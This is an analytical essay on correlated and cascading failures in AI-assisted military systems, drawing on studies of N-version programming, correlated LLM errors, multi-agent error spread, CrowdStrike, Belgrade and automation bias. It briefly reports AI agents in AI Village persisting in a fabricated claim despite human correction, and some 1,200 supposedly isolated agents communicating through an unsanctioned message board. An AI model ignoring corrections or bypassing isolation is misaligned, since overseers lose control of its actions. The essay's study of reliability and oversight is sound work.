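The best-known test of independence used a military problem. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program read simulated radar points and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers gave all the students the same specification, told them not to discuss it, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 test cases.

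Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a well-tested reference version. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

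About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, each program had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line, and more than one student remembered that the angle between them could be zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Programs from different universities shared faults too, so a common teacher cannot explain them.

The experiment used one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that voting may improve reliability less than the theory of independent failures predicts. Supporters of N-version programming still attacked the experiment, and the two researchers later complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had misdescribed it.

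Independence is also hard to verify when systems are very reliable. Two programs that each fail once in a million runs should fail together once in a trillion if their failures are independent, and nobody can run enough tests to check that. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that engineers can neither demonstrate independence by experiment at such low failure rates nor safely assume it.

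Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with an expected 115. Many programs had the same geometrical error, calculating the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the tool or the programming language did not eliminate the shared failures.

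Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 cases for a single program to 131 for a group of three voting by majority. However, one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and any two sound programs can outvote a bad one. Voting did much less to correct the shared mistake. The published figures imply that the groups with any failures failed on about 416 cases on average, close to the maximum of 419. All the accepted programs from one tool, OpenAI's Codex, were free of failures, so a buyer who had known which tool was best would have done better without a vote.

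Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues tested twelve models on 224 programming problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 percent of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. Mixing models helped, since the share fell below 30 percent when all the programs came from one model.

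### Correlated errors in language models

These experiments tested AI-written software. Language models can also give wrong answers when staff ask them about a report or an image, and there is now a good deal of evidence on how often different models get the same questions wrong.

The largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), examined more than 350 models. It used 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions from another, and 20 models' ratings of job applicants. On the first leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On the second, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

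It is worse for two models to give the same wrong answer than to give different wrong answers. If they give different grid references, an analyst can see that at least one is wrong, but if they give the same false reference, the second appears to confirm the first. Kim and colleagues showed that a model marking another's work accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself, so it overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself.

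They also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies. Joint failures can still become rarer as models improve. For example, two models with a 5 percent error rate and an error correlation of 0.4 fail together on about 2.2 percent of cases. If the error rate falls to 2 percent while the correlation rises to 0.7, they fail together on 1.4 percent. The improved pair is safer, but the second model is right in a smaller share of the cases the first gets wrong.

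A majority vote of several models can even be less accurate than the best model alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent on a legal test, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer. But the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average, and they often outvoted those that were right.

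Forecasting is closer to intelligence work than a legal exam is. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the errors rise and fall exactly together. For comparison, Spiro cites earlier research on human crowds, in which the correlation between people's errors was typically 0.1 to 0.3. All three models also overestimated the chance of a yes answer.

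The 0.77 figure probably overstates how alike the models are. Spiro measures an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so a surprising event pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. Two forecasters who answered "50 percent" to everything would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any mistaken belief. The comparison with people is therefore fair only if the earlier research used similar questions and the same measure. The models are also several generations old.

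Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, put a number on how much a group of similar models is worth. They had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, bet against each other on which of two answers to a question was true. The market price then served as the group's estimate. The errors of any two copies had a correlation of about 0.70. To convert this into a number of independent forecasters, Begin and colleagues used a standard formula:

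effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

Here N is the number of forecasters and r is the correlation of their errors. The formula holds because averaging N independent estimates divides the variance of the error by N, but correlation multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (N − 1)r. With N = 10 and r = 0.70, the ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. As N grows, the result approaches 1/r, so even a million copies would be equivalent to only 1.43.

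The experiment's results matched the formula. The market of ten copies was right 67.6 percent of the time, no better than a single copy at 70.2 percent, and markets of up to 40 copies did not improve on that.

The same correlation determines how often two checkers fail together. If both have error rate p, the chance is p² + r × p(1 − p). For checkers that are each wrong 5 percent of the time:

| Correlation of errors | Both fail | Share of the first checker's errors that the second catches | Independent checkers that ten are worth |
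|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.25% | 95% | 10 |
| 0.30 (the example of easy and hard cases) | 1.69% | 66% | 2.7 |
| 0.40 (different small models, Begin and colleagues) | 2.2% | 57% | 2.2 |
| 0.70 (copies of one model, Begin and colleagues) | 3.6% | 29% | 1.4 |
| 1 (identical errors) | 5% | 0% | 1 |

The two measured correlations come from small models answering deliberately misleading questions about popular misconceptions. The models were also wrong much more than 5 percent of the time. Nobody has published the equivalent numbers for Maven, so the table shows how much correlation can matter, but not how often military systems fail together.

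Begin and colleagues also found one cause of the similarity. Developers commonly finish a chatbot's training with preference optimisation, which makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of answers that people or other models rate highly. In one family of open models, this step raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 in the small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the large one. The large version's accuracy rose too, from 68 to 78 percent, so a developer would have good reason to keep the step.

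### The dispute over question difficulty

Most of these studies compare models with a simple baseline, such as random choice among the wrong answers. Jo, Garg and Raghavan object in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) that this baseline ignores how hard each question is. Two models that both answer the easy questions correctly and miss the hard ones will have similar results even if they have nothing else in common. Nikhil Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues, so he is partly criticizing his own earlier method.

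Jo and colleagues reanalysed the two leaderboards with item response theory, a method examiners use to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the same answers. After they allowed for ability and difficulty, most of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

The method can mistake a blind spot shared by all the models for question difficulty, because it estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. When Jo and colleagues next analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have a lot in common, they found almost no similarity beyond what difficulty explained. Similarity among those models appeared when they added models from other companies. On the leaderboard with more varied models, the remaining similarities followed the models' developers and families instead of their strengths in particular subjects, and Jo and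 colleagues conclude that some of that similarity is real. They could not tell whether this was true on the other leaderboard.

They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement, so the amount of "excess" similarity depends on what the researcher treats as normal.

The dispute matters little to a commander who wants to know how often two checks will fail together. In the example with easy and hard cases, difficulty accounts for all of the correlation, because errors are independent within each group. A perfect version of Jo and colleagues' method would therefore find no excess similarity, yet both checkers fail together on 1.69 percent of cases. Knight and Leveson made the same point about their programs, writing that for someone operating the system, "it does not matter why programs fail on the same input".

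The right remedy depends on the cause. If two models fail together because they share training data or methods, a model trained differently could catch some of the errors. If the photograph is too blurred, another model will probably fail as well, and the commander needs to wait or get a better photograph. If the photograph is hard for every model but easy for a person, an experienced analyst is a much better second check than another model. Researchers can't distinguish the last two situations by comparing models only with each other, so they would need to test people on the same cases.

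### The CrowdStrike outage

Shared faults can also stop systems altogether. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. But many of the affected devices belonged to organisations that run critical services. TechTarget reported that the outage halted airline services and disrupted health care organisations and government agencies.

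The fault was simple. CrowdStrike's program on each computer reads small files that describe new kinds of attack. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the new file required the program to examine a 21st piece of information, but the program had supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing item, it accessed memory it should not have, and Windows crashed.

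CrowdStrike had several checks that might have caught this, but none did. Its tests during development, a later stress test and the first files it sent to customers all used a "wildcard" for the 21st item, which accepts any value, so the program never had to look for that item. Another piece of software checked each new file before release, but it was built on the wrong assumption that the program would supply all 21 items. Having several checks therefore gave a false impression of safety, because none of them ran the program with a file that required a specific value for the 21st item.

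CrowdStrike also sent out the file without a staged rollout, in which a company updates a few computers first and checks that they still work before updating the rest. By 29 July, about 99 percent of its Windows sensors were back online.

The CrowdStrike outage was a clear common-cause failure, because airlines and hospitals had each installed the same faulty program and did not pass the fault to each other. It was not an AI failure, and CrowdStrike states that the faulty file was separate from the AI models in its product. An armed force could suffer a similar failure if an update disabled a model that several functions depended on, or if the computers running the model went down.

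In most ways, a wrong answer from a model is harder to deal with than a computer crash. Staff can see at once that a crashed computer needs a backup, but a model that misidentifies a type of vehicle keeps working. Its other answers may be excellent, so several offices could use the wrong one before anyone noticed. Engineers could also trace the CrowdStrike crash to a single mismatch and correct it, but no single line of code makes a language model confuse two vehicles, and retraining it to fix that mistake may change its other answers.

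Model errors do have one advantage. They usually affect only certain inputs, while the CrowdStrike fault crashed computers whatever their users were doing.

### How far buying from several vendors helps

Using several vendors is a good defence against an outage like CrowdStrike's. Computers with a different security product kept running that day, and an office with a second language model can carry on if the first one stops. Having several vendors also helps if one of them has a dispute with a government, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon. The Pentagon's move to eight vendors is therefore clearly useful, provided that staff can switch models quickly and the alternatives do not all depend on the same data centre or software layer. If staff could reach all eight models only through Maven, for example, they would lose access to all of them if Maven went down.

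The protection against wrong answers is much weaker. Begin and colleagues found an error correlation of about 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between models from different developers. At a correlation of 0.40, eight models answering the same question would be equivalent to only about 2.1 independent ones, compared with 1.4 for eight copies of a single model.

Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the gain could be even smaller. After allowing for accuracy, two models from the same company on the 71-model leaderboard chose the same wrong answer only about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies. On the larger leaderboard the difference was about 7 points, and sharing a basic design added roughly 8 more points.

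Models from different companies can make similar errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested systems in which one model checked the work of others. A large Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, made errors more like those of Google's Gemma than like those of a smaller Qwen. Using a checker from another family did not reduce the overlap in errors, but pairing a model that was reluctant to commit with a more decisive one did help. The study compared only six arrangements, so this result is promising but may not hold generally.

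Buyers could measure how diverse models are. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended questions and compared them using file compression. If two answers compress much better together than apart, they share a lot of structure. After adjustments for length and the mix of characters, pairs of models with less shared structure were less likely to give the same wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. In majority votes, groups of five models chosen for their diversity gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than other equally capable groups. The improvement is modest, but the method needs only the models' answers, so an armed force could use it on commercial models without access to their inner workings.

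Switching vendors does not help if all of them lack the same information. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies this problem mathematically for models that learn from one shared set of examples. Suppose that one image in 10,000 shows a particular missile launcher, and that developers train their models on the same 10,000 randomly chosen images. There is a 37 percent chance that none of the images shows the launcher, in which case every model trained on them may miss it. Training more models on those images would not help, but if developers separately collected another 10,000 images, the chance that neither set shows the launcher would be about 14 percent.

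Commercial models have a gap of this kind in their knowledge of classified material. If a new enemy vehicle appears only in classified images, probably none of the eight vendors' models has learned to recognise it. An enemy who discovered such a gap could exploit it.

The protection a military gets from having several vendors depends on how it uses them. A military that approves eight vendors may still use only one model for each task. If intelligence staff use one model and logistics staff use another, a flaw in a single model will affect fewer functions, but each function still relies on one model. If staff run two models on the same target, they can treat a disagreement as a reason to look more closely. The legal test suggests that this would be worthwhile, since at least one of the 15 models was nearly always right even when the majority was wrong. Agreement is less informative because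 models often make the same mistake.

A better second check would use different evidence. If two language models read the same out-of-date intelligence report, it will mislead both. A new photograph or a radar track may be wrong too, but usually for other reasons, which is why the camera and radar in the earlier example failed together in only 0.09 percent of cases.

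## Errors that pass from one system to the next

An error in one system can spread to others whose own models work well. A planner may then find the same mistake in a report, a database and a briefing, with no sign that all three come from one doubtful detection.

### How a guess turns into a fact

The following example is invented, although it uses the kinds of tools that armed forces now have.

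1. A computer-vision model finds a vehicle under netting beside a farm and labels it a missile launcher, with 55 percent confidence. An analyst adds a note that it may be a fuel truck.
2. A language model condenses forty such reports into one page for the morning briefing. The line about the farm now reads "missile launcher under netting", without the percentage or the note.
3. A software agent copies the line into a target database. The record has boxes for type, place and date, but none for doubt.
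4. A planner wants a second opinion and asks a different tool whether anything supports the detection. The tool finds the database record and answers that a separate source also lists a launcher at the farm.
5. The planner marks the target as confirmed. A logistics system then reserves munitions for the strike and sends supply convoys the long way round the farm.

Only the vision model was wrong about the vehicle. The summary was short because the staff wanted it short, and the search tool correctly returned a matching record. But this is still a cascading failure, because the error has now spread from intelligence to targeting and logistics.

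The odds that the vehicle is a launcher start at 55 to 45. If the planner treats the database as an independent source that is right nine times out of ten, its false confirmation multiplies the odds by nine, to 11 to 1, or about 92 percent. Another copy in a second database would raise the planner's estimate to 99 percent. The correct figure is still 55 percent, because nobody has looked at the vehicle again.

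Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, attribute such errors to the format of the hand-off. Whether a model prefers an answer narrowly or overwhelmingly, it produces the same label, search query or database entry, and the next system receives only that. In their tests, attaching a signal of uncertainty to the hand-off made every receiving model less overconfident. They doubt that a bare percentage is enough, because it does not show why the answer is doubtful. The reason matters because netting over a vehicle calls for another photograph, while an ambiguous request calls for a question to the person who made it. They would prefer to pass on part of the first model's internal state, which would be difficult between commercial models from different companies.

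### The Belgrade embassy and other precedents

People passed errors from one system to the next long before language models existed. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. CIA director George Tenet explained the causes to Congress in his *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999).

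The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military supply agency. The CIA had a street address but needed coordinates, and none of its three maps showed the building. An intelligence officer estimated the position with a land-navigation technique that gives only an approximate location. The estimated position was that of the embassy, about 300 metres from the real headquarters.

Three CIA meetings then reviewed the target, but nobody asked how the officer had located it, and the mistake "took on the mantle of fact". The CIA's target package contained no warning about the location, so military reviewers assumed it was accurate. They compared its coordinates with a database into which an analyst had already put the target's location, which Tenet called a "circular process". Another check, for protected buildings nearby, failed for a different reason. The databases that listed the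 embassy still placed it about four miles away, at an address it had left in 1996. (Out-of-date data also appears to have contributed to the school strike in Minab.)

Some American officials knew where the embassy was, but nobody consulted them. An intelligence officer who heard of the target by chance remembered that the supply headquarters was a block away, and telephoned the military task force in Naples three days before the strike. When he called again on the day of the strike, the aircraft was already on its way. More links between these people and the targeting staff would have lowered the risk.

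Doubts can also disappear from a whole body of analysis. In 2004 a US Senate committee found that CIA assessments of Iraq's weapons had built on earlier work "without carrying forward the uncertainties of the underlying judgments", according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned*. The committee called this "layering".

AI agents have produced a similar case by themselves. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) describes AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name, and every agent that found the file took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. Using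 models from different companies did not prevent the error from spreading, and correcting the agents in conversation did not stop it because the file was still there.

Agents can spread behaviour as well as false facts. The AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) reports that in July 2026 roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board.

### A simple spreading model

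Whether an error dies out or spreads depends on how many systems receive it and how often they repeat it. Suppose that each wrong output reaches n other systems, and that each of them repeats it with probability q. One error then produces on average R = nq new ones. Those produce R² more, the next round R³, and so on. Counting the original, the expected total is:

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R), if R is below 1

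With q = 0.2, the totals are:

| Links from each system (n) | R | Expected total of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 5 | 1.0 | No limit |
| 6 | 1.2 | No limit |

A second link adds less than half an error to the total, a fourth adds two and a half, and a fifth removes any limit on the total. An armed force that has connected several systems without much trouble might therefore wrongly expect one more connection to be harmless. With four links, a small rise in q from 0.2 to 0.25 also removes the limit, because it brings R to 1.

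Crossing the threshold might not be obvious at first. With six links and q = 0.2, about 63 percent of errors would still die out by chance, including 26 percent that no system repeats. Staff could see a long series of small, contained mistakes before one spread widely.

The model leaves out correction, which can make a large difference near the threshold even when checks are imperfect. If checks catch a share c of the repeated errors before they travel further, R becomes nq(1 − c). With six links and q = 0.2, catching a quarter of the repeated errors lowers R from 1.2 to 0.9 and the expected total to 10. Catching half lowers the total to 2.5, as would cutting the links from six to three without any checks.

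It also leaves out saturation. In an organisation with 40 systems, at most 40 can have a given error, and the spread slows as fewer systems remain for it to reach. Near the threshold, "no limit" means the error could reach a large part of the organisation.

Two other simplifications make the model too optimistic. It gives every system the same number of links, but a shared platform such as Maven has far more links than each function it serves, so an error in the platform's common data could reach all of those functions in one step. The model also keeps q constant, but in the invented example each copy of the error made the next acceptance more likely. The planner accepted the launcher because it seemed to come from two sources.

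The model shows how a few extra connections could change the risk abruptly. But no military values for n or q are public, so nobody outside the armed forces can tell whether any military is close to the threshold.

### Networks that depend on each other

Sudden collapse can also occur when systems stop working instead of giving wrong answers. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) studied pairs of networks that need each other, such as power stations and the computers that control them, which run on the stations' electricity.

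In a model of two interdependent networks, each node depends on a partner in the other network. When some nodes in the first network fail, their partners in the second fail too. Those failures cut other nodes off from the main connected part of the second network. The isolated nodes stop working and cause their partners in the first network to fail, and the process repeats until no more nodes fail.

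A single large network with random connections has a connected core if its nodes average more than one link each. Two interdependent networks need an average of about 2.45 links per node. When the average falls just below that threshold, the share of working nodes drops from about half to almost none. With an average of four links per node, a single network keeps its core until 75 percent of its nodes have failed, but an interdependent pair collapses after one network loses about 39 percent of its nodes.

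Hubs, nodes with unusually many links, help a single network survive random failures. Buldyrev and colleagues also found that hubs make an interdependent pair of networks more vulnerable, because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other and fail with it.

Military systems could depend on each other in this way if, for example, an AI tool managed the communications network that carried its own data. But the nodes in the model have no backups, and a headquarters that can switch to radio, paper maps or another language model would not fail so completely. Extra links within a network protect it in this model because they carry support, but in the spreading model they carry errors and so do harm.

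### Experiments with AI agents

When one agent reviews another's work, it may repeat a mistake, correct it, or replace a right answer with a wrong one (*Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026). Several experiments in 2026 measured how often such outcomes occur.

In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a single hand-off between two models. The first model drafted an answer, and the second received the same task, the evidence needed to solve it and, in some runs, the draft. They tested five receiving models on five sets of tasks, including database queries and questions about several documents. Correct drafts helped, but of the 2,667 answers that the receiving models got right alone, 297 (11.1 percent) became wrong after the models saw the draft. The rate reached 32 percent in the worst combination of model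 and task. In 77 of the 82 failures the researchers examined, the receiving model had copied the draft's wrong answer.

Simple precautions did little. Labelling the draft as unverified tool output made no clear difference, and neither did telling the receiving model to prioritize the evidence. Even when the receiving model answered the question before seeing the draft, it often switched to the draft's wrong answer afterwards. Stronger drafting models made fewer mistakes, but the receiving models still copied some of them.

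The 11.1 percent is not an estimate of q, because it includes questions for which the draft was right and excludes questions that the receiver could not answer alone, on which it most often followed a wrong draft. The chance that a receiver would repeat a wrong answer was therefore higher than 11.1 percent.

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, June 2026) found much more correction. The researchers ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, on ten subjects such as photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. Each agent read the question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own. The researchers split the answers into single claims and scored them against reference facts, partly with a language model as judge. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average hallucination score in the three-agent chains fell from 0.42 for the first agent to 0.27 for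 the last.

They also followed individual claims from one agent to the next:

| Outcome at the next agent | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| False claim corrected | 35.2% |
| False claim preserved | 21.3% |
| False claim weakened | 19.4% |
| Claim deleted | 11.4% |
| False claim amplified | 7.3% |
| True claim distorted or wrongly removed | 3.8% |
| Claim changed in another way | 1.6% |

The main result exaggerates the benefit of review. Each model's average score matches the average for one position in the chain, which implies that GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 third. Part of the improvement may therefore be due to Llama 3 scoring better than GPT-5.3. In a separate test that varied the order, GPT-5.3 scored about 0.33 when it answered last, compared with 0.42 when it answered first. Reading earlier answers did seem to help, but by less than the main result suggests.

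Jamshidi and colleagues measured factual accuracy separately and found that it fell from 0.789 to 0.769 over the three-agent chains. The agents removed some true details along with the false ones. A staff summary could lose a caveat in the same way, since a caveat is also a detail that makes a text longer and less certain.

Automated scoring is another source of doubt. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-scored an experiment in which three agents planned a trip from partly false information, and found that the automated judge had penalised agents for reporting their teammates' mistakes. A similar judge could make errors seem to spread when agents were catching them.

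Short chains also cannot show the abrupt change in the spreading model, because each agent passes its answer to only one other, so n is 1 and R cannot exceed 1. In the June study, just under 30 percent of the claims were false and survived at full strength or grew worse. If q had that value in a system where every output had four readers, R would be about 1.1.

The November benchmark in *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) covers more complicated arrangements. It has 1,500 questions from ten subject areas and question sets. For the main tests, the researchers used questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and inserted errors into six arrangements of agents, including a chain, a vote, a debate and a mesh, each run on three Qwen models. Average accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points when the error entered at one agent, and by 16 to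 27 points when it was in the input that all the agents shared.

In this experiment, the other agents limited most of the damage when an error spread from one agent (propagation), but they had little defence against an error in their shared input (a common cause). The invented launcher was at first one line in one briefing. It became a common cause when the software agent copied it into the database, where every tool that searched the database could read it.

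How much accuracy fell also depended on how the agents were arranged. With one Qwen model, an error in the shared input reduced the mesh's accuracy from 38 to 8 percent, but reduced that of a group with a feedback loop only from 34 to 28 percent. The largest model was the most accurate before the researchers inserted errors, but it still lost 21 to 33 points when the shared input was wrong.

Yu and colleagues could partly predict these effects. They measured how strongly each agent reacted to bad input, then combined the measurements based on which agents received output from which others. Their predicted ranking of how much errors would affect the final answer correlated at 0.84 with the actual ranking, compared with 0.47 for a method that ignored the steps in between. An armed force could use the same approach to estimate how errors spread through its own systems if it recorded what each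 tool received and produced.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded steps between the original error and the first visible symptom. In one collection of failures, the median was 8.5 steps for misread observations and 5 for invented facts. In long runs by one agent system, 90 percent of the failures contained evidence contradicting the error, but the agents had not used it. Similarly, officials who knew the embassy's address played no part in choosing the Belgrade target. Because the researchers selected failed runs, their figures do not show how many errors agents corrected in successful ones.

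Correction rates vary by task. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of planner, executor and critic agents, in which the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. A flawed plan in the first step was the best predictor of failure.

### Laboratory tasks and staff work

The hand-offs in these experiments resemble military staff work quite closely. A model that reviews another's draft does much the same job as an assistant that turns an intelligence report into a briefing. But the subject matter is very different, which probably makes the laboratory agents look better at correcting errors than military ones would be.

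An agent can check a false statement about photosynthesis against what it learned in training, but it has no such knowledge of a vehicle that parked beside a farm this morning. Even among general subjects, the hallucination score in the June study ranged from 0.27 for photosynthesis to 0.49 for black holes. When Gong and colleagues withheld the evidence for each question from the receiving models, the models relied much more on the draft than when they had it. A military tool that sees only a database record, without the original image, similarly lacks the evidence to check that record.

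Laboratory errors also last for only one question, because the researchers check the agents' answer against a known one and then start afresh. A military database can keep an error for years, as with the embassy's old address, and staff may not learn the truth until after a strike. An error that is used repeatedly has many more chances to spread than one in a chain of three agents.

Unlike most of the laboratory agents, staff can correct errors by ordering another photograph, telephoning the analyst who wrote the first report, or asking someone who has visited the building. To do this, they need to know where a claim came from. The planner in the invented example would probably have asked for a new image if the second tool had shown that its "separate source" was a copy of the first detection.

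## Human review and the Minab school strike

The person who gives final approval for a strike can stop an error wherever it began, and officials often point to that person as the safeguard against faulty software. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war against Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the city of Minab. They killed at least 157 people, the vast majority of them children, according to Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths. Press investigations trace the strike to out-of-date American intelligence, which neither the software nor the people who reviewed the target caught.

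### What an approver needs

An approver needs time to examine the target before deciding. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had about a minute to decide. AI could help by assembling the evidence faster, but if commanders use the time saved to strike more targets, each target may get no more attention than before.

The approver also needs information that doesn't come from the recommendation. Officials at three CIA meetings passed the Belgrade target because their only evidence was the original, mistaken location. When one platform shows a detection, a map label and an intelligence record side by side, they look like three pieces of evidence, but all three may come from one old database entry. A second AI model may not help either, since it can miss the same things as the first.

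An officer's authority to refuse a target depends on both rank and pressure. When superiors want more targets by morning, every refusal counts against the officer, while approving a highly ranked target seems safe until something goes wrong. A ranked list can add to the pressure because the officer may have to explain skipping a target near the top but not approving it.

Finally, the approver needs enough skill to see that something is odd. Analysts learn much of this skill by building target files themselves, and software does a growing share of that work. If 20 people can do what took more than 2,000 in 2003, far fewer people will get the practice.

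A weakness in one condition can cancel the others. As a rough model, the share of bad targets that an approver stops is:

share stopped = t × i × s × a

Here t is the chance that the approver has time to look, i the chance that the available information would reveal the error, s the chance that the approver notices it, and a the chance that a refusal stands. If all four are 80 percent, the approver stops only 41 percent of bad targets. If i is zero, the approver stops none, no matter how long they study the file.

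More mistakes also get through when the list of targets is longer. If 1 percent of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong and approvers stop 41 percent of those, about six wrong targets get through. With 100 targets and the same error rates, the average is 0.6. These percentages are invented, but if targets were proposed ten times faster, either the recommendations or the review would have to improve a lot to keep the number of mistakes constant.

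### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. People may act on a wrong recommendation or overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how people respond to AI advice in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified an aircraft as their own side's or an adversary's. Some then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either highly trained or not. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little more knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task and the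 description of the adviser also affected how people responded.

The participants were members of the public and no lives depended on their answers, so trained targeting staff may behave differently. If they behave the same way, a fast rollout of these tools is a bad idea. Maven had over 100,000 users by September 2026, and the little knowledge gained from a short course may lead many of them to trust it too much.

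In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues briefly showed participants aerial images. Participants decided from memory whether a target was an enemy, then heard a machine's opinion before deciding whether to fire. The machine's advice was random. Participants reversed their decision in more than half of the cases where it disagreed with them, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent. They couldn't look at the images again, so some deference was reasonable for anyone who didn't know that the advice was worthless. Some deference is also reasonable for a commander who sees a recommendation but not the evidence behind it.

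Experience protects only partly against automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess breast scans with suggestions from a supposed AI system. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced and very experienced radiologists both gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists were right only 20 percent of the time and the very experienced ones 45 percent.

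An armed force can't tell from a good overall record whether its approvers are checking the recommendations they receive. If 99 percent of recommendations are sound, someone who approves all of them will be right 99 percent of the time. Airport security managers face a similar problem, and they test their staff by inserting false images of weapons into the X-ray scans. Targeting staff could test approvers in exercises by inserting targets they know to be bad.

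### The pace of targeting in Iran

The first day of the Iran campaign had 1,000 targets, an average of about one every 86 seconds. If one person spent half an hour reviewing each target, the work would take 500 hours. That would require 63 people working eight-hour shifts, with about 21 on duty at any time. Requiring two people to check each target separately would double the number of reviewers.

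The half-hour review time is an assumption, not a military standard. A reviewer could compare one building with a recent photograph in a few minutes, while a full estimate of the likely harm to civilians could take much longer. Still, 21 reviewers on duty at all times would outnumber the entire 20-person targeting cell in the American exercises.

Staff could have done much of this work before the war, because fixed targets stay in the same place. At half an hour each, one person working 160 hours a month could review 320 of them, so three or four people could have covered 1,000 in a month. The speed of the first day is a poor excuse for a wrong record of a building that had been there for years, though it better explains errors about mobile launchers, which staff can locate only shortly before a strike.

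Review also suffers when planners keep adding targets at the last moment, and this seems to have happened in Iran.

### How the school became a target

The school stood beside a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. In July 2026, CNN published a detailed account of the failure, which Yuan (2026) summarised for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*. Satellite images from 2013 showed the base and the school in a single compound. By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. Images from December 2025 appeared to show people playing in the schoolyard.

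Bloomberg published an investigation of the strike in September, citing Pentagon officials with direct knowledge of the internal inquiry. Kalinin (2026) relates in *Провал разведки и технологий* that American military intelligence went on classifying the school's site as an IRGC facility for years. One American analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded it, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main database planners used for targets, and nobody copied the information across.

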